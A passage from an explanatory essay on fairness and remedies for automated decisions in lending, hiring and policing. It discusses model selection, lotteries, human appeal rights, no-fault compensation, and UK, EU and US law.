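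The UK has no equivalent law on AI. Its public bodies must instead consider how their work affects equality between groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it hadn't done enough to find out whether its face recognition software was biased. The police chiefs therefore couldn't lawfully ignore the laboratory's findings, but the duty didn't require them to use a particular threshold.

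The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises more specific rules. The government plans independent bias testing for police technology and a new watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using a system. These were still proposals in November 2026. The data protection regulator has already audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

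An April 2025 White House memorandum gave US federal agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before using it, arranging human oversight and offering people a way to appeal. It allows waivers and doesn't bind private lenders and employers, which are subject mainly to older discrimination and credit laws.

### Choosing a different model

Equally accurate models can make different mistakes, so a developer can train many and pick the one that treats people most evenly. For the 1,000 people, the developer might find a model that still makes 60 mistakes but exposes everyone to the same 6% risk, lower than they faced with the loan officers. Such a model would satisfy aggregationists, as well as those who forbid any increase in risk and those who want equal error rates.

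Training extra models often takes few resources, but a developer who picks the one that looks fairest can easily mistake luck for fairness. Suppose that 100 models all have a true error rate of 40% for people with the trait, and that the developer tests each on 50 such people. If the models' test results vary independently, the best one will have a measured error rate of about 23%. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on new people, because its results may differ, as happened in Amsterdam when a corrected model became biased in a different direction on the next set of applicants.

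Evening out the errors shifts some of the new wrongs onto people without the trait. The more even machine makes 34 more mistakes about them than the original one, and the loan officers would have judged some of those people correctly. These people can still complain that they are newly wronged, but no longer that they belong to a group the lender exposed to more risk.

American employment law gives employers a reason to look for such models. If a hiring test rejects one race or sex much more often, the employer must show that the test is necessary for the job. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing these rules, so applicants depend more on bringing their own cases. The rules also protect only groups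 that the law recognises, so they do not cover people with an unusual trait found across those groups.

### Varying models and drawing lots

If lenders share a model, they may all reject the same people. Using different models helps if the models make different mistakes. Deciding close calls by lottery can help even if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 reliable borrowers apply to ten lenders that all use the same machine to decide. Sixty of them score close to the cut-off, and the machine wrongly refuses 24 of those 60. Every lender refuses the same 24. If each lender instead tossed a coin for each of the 60, it would wrongly refuse about 30 of them, six more than the machine does. But each borrower would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being refused by all ten lenders, and there is a 94% chance that all 60 would get a loan from at least one lender.

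Lotteries sacrifice little accuracy when a machine's judgement of close cases is barely better than guessing, but more when its judgement is good. They don't help a borrower whom the machine confidently misjudges, and most people with the unusual trait may be in that position. A lender that refuses someone by lot can't give her any reason except bad luck. Lotteries therefore make most sense for choices that many institutions make about the same people, and little sense for a decision a person faces once, such as bail.

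### Notice, reasons and appeal

Someone who knows that a machine refused her, and why, can ask a person to review the decision. This remedy comes closest to answering the complaint of a borrower wronged by the switch from loan officers to a machine, because the officers would have approved her.

If all 60 people whom the machine wrongly refused appealed, and the officers judged them afresh, the officers would correct 40 of the mistakes. If only half appealed, the officers would correct about 20. If the officers were also reluctant to contradict the machine, and reversed only half as many refusals, they would correct about 10. Unreliable borrowers can appeal too, and officers would wrongly approve some of them. People with the time and confidence to appeal are likely to gain most.

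Explaining a decision to the person it affects helps correct some mistakes more than others. A borrower who learns that the lender refused her because of a missed payment can show that the payment was somebody else's. But if the system has learned a false rule about irregular employment, and her employment is irregular, she has no factual error to point out. A lender that compares successful appeals may still notice that many involve the same kind of case, and it could then send such cases straight to its officers. Some people can't appeal because they never hear about the decision, such as someone police quietly investigate after a face search suggests them as a suspect.

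In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to take such cases to a human. Huq considers several justifications, including accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the wish for an individual judgement, and finds that none supports a general right. Huq would instead let people go to court to demand a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that meets proper standards of accuracy and equal treatment.

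Huq's proposal would do more for the 100 people with the trait than for any one borrower. If a court made the lender improve its machine, the risk would fall for everyone in the group, including those who would never appeal. But a machine that meets a sensible standard can still refuse a reliable borrower, who would then have no remedy. Susienka, who thinks people are owed a decision by someone who takes responsibility for it, would also say that Huq's right leaves out what matters in the gravest cases. An institution could both test its system and have people review individual decisions.

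European law already gives people a version of the right that Huq doubts. The EU's data protection regulation restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. When it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, that person may ask for human review and contest the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions by machine alone, but they must still tell people about significant ones and offer human review.

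The United States has no general right of this kind. Federal law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, but does not require them to reconsider it. From January 2027, California will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them. These businesses will also have to let people opt out or, in many cases, offer an appeal to a person instead.

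### Compensation without proof of fault

An operator can still compensate people for a mistake that nobody can undo. Courts usually award damages only if the victim proves that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective. But a company can harm a predictable number of people without doing anything blameworthy, as in Simpson and Müller's example of the malaria drug. A no-fault scheme compensates those people without requiring such proof.

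Vaccines provide a working model. They make almost everyone safer but seriously injure a few people whom doctors can't identify beforehand. Since the 1980s, the United States has taxed each dose and used the money to compensate people with recognised injuries, who don't have to show that anybody made a mistake. Britain has a similar rule for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer must pay them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

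Such a scheme could answer the objection that the 40 newly wronged people lose out for the benefit of others. If every mistake costs its victim £1,000, replacing the loan officers with the machine saves 80 people £80,000 and costs 40 others £40,000. The £80,000 saved could pay for full compensation and leave £40,000. In practice, the lender would probably have to pay, since it can't easily collect money from people who don't know they avoided a mistake. Having to pay would also give the lender a reason to find out what the 40 have in common.

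The victims of a lending model are much harder to identify than the victims of a crash. A refused borrower can't prove that she would have repaid the loan, let alone that a loan officer would have approved it. A scheme could pay everyone whose refusal was overturned on review, but it would miss those who never asked for a review. Small harms are easier to compensate. Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist, told Wilding and Boffey that police detained him for 30 minutes after face recognition cameras misidentified him, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court. A fixed payment for each such stop would be quicker and cheaper for everyone than going to court, although it wouldn't settle whether the police should use the cameras.

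The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a faulty system won't have to prove negligence, and a court may presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the cost of a wrongly refused loan or job. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm from AI. Neither measure would help a civilian whom a weapon misidentified as a fighter.
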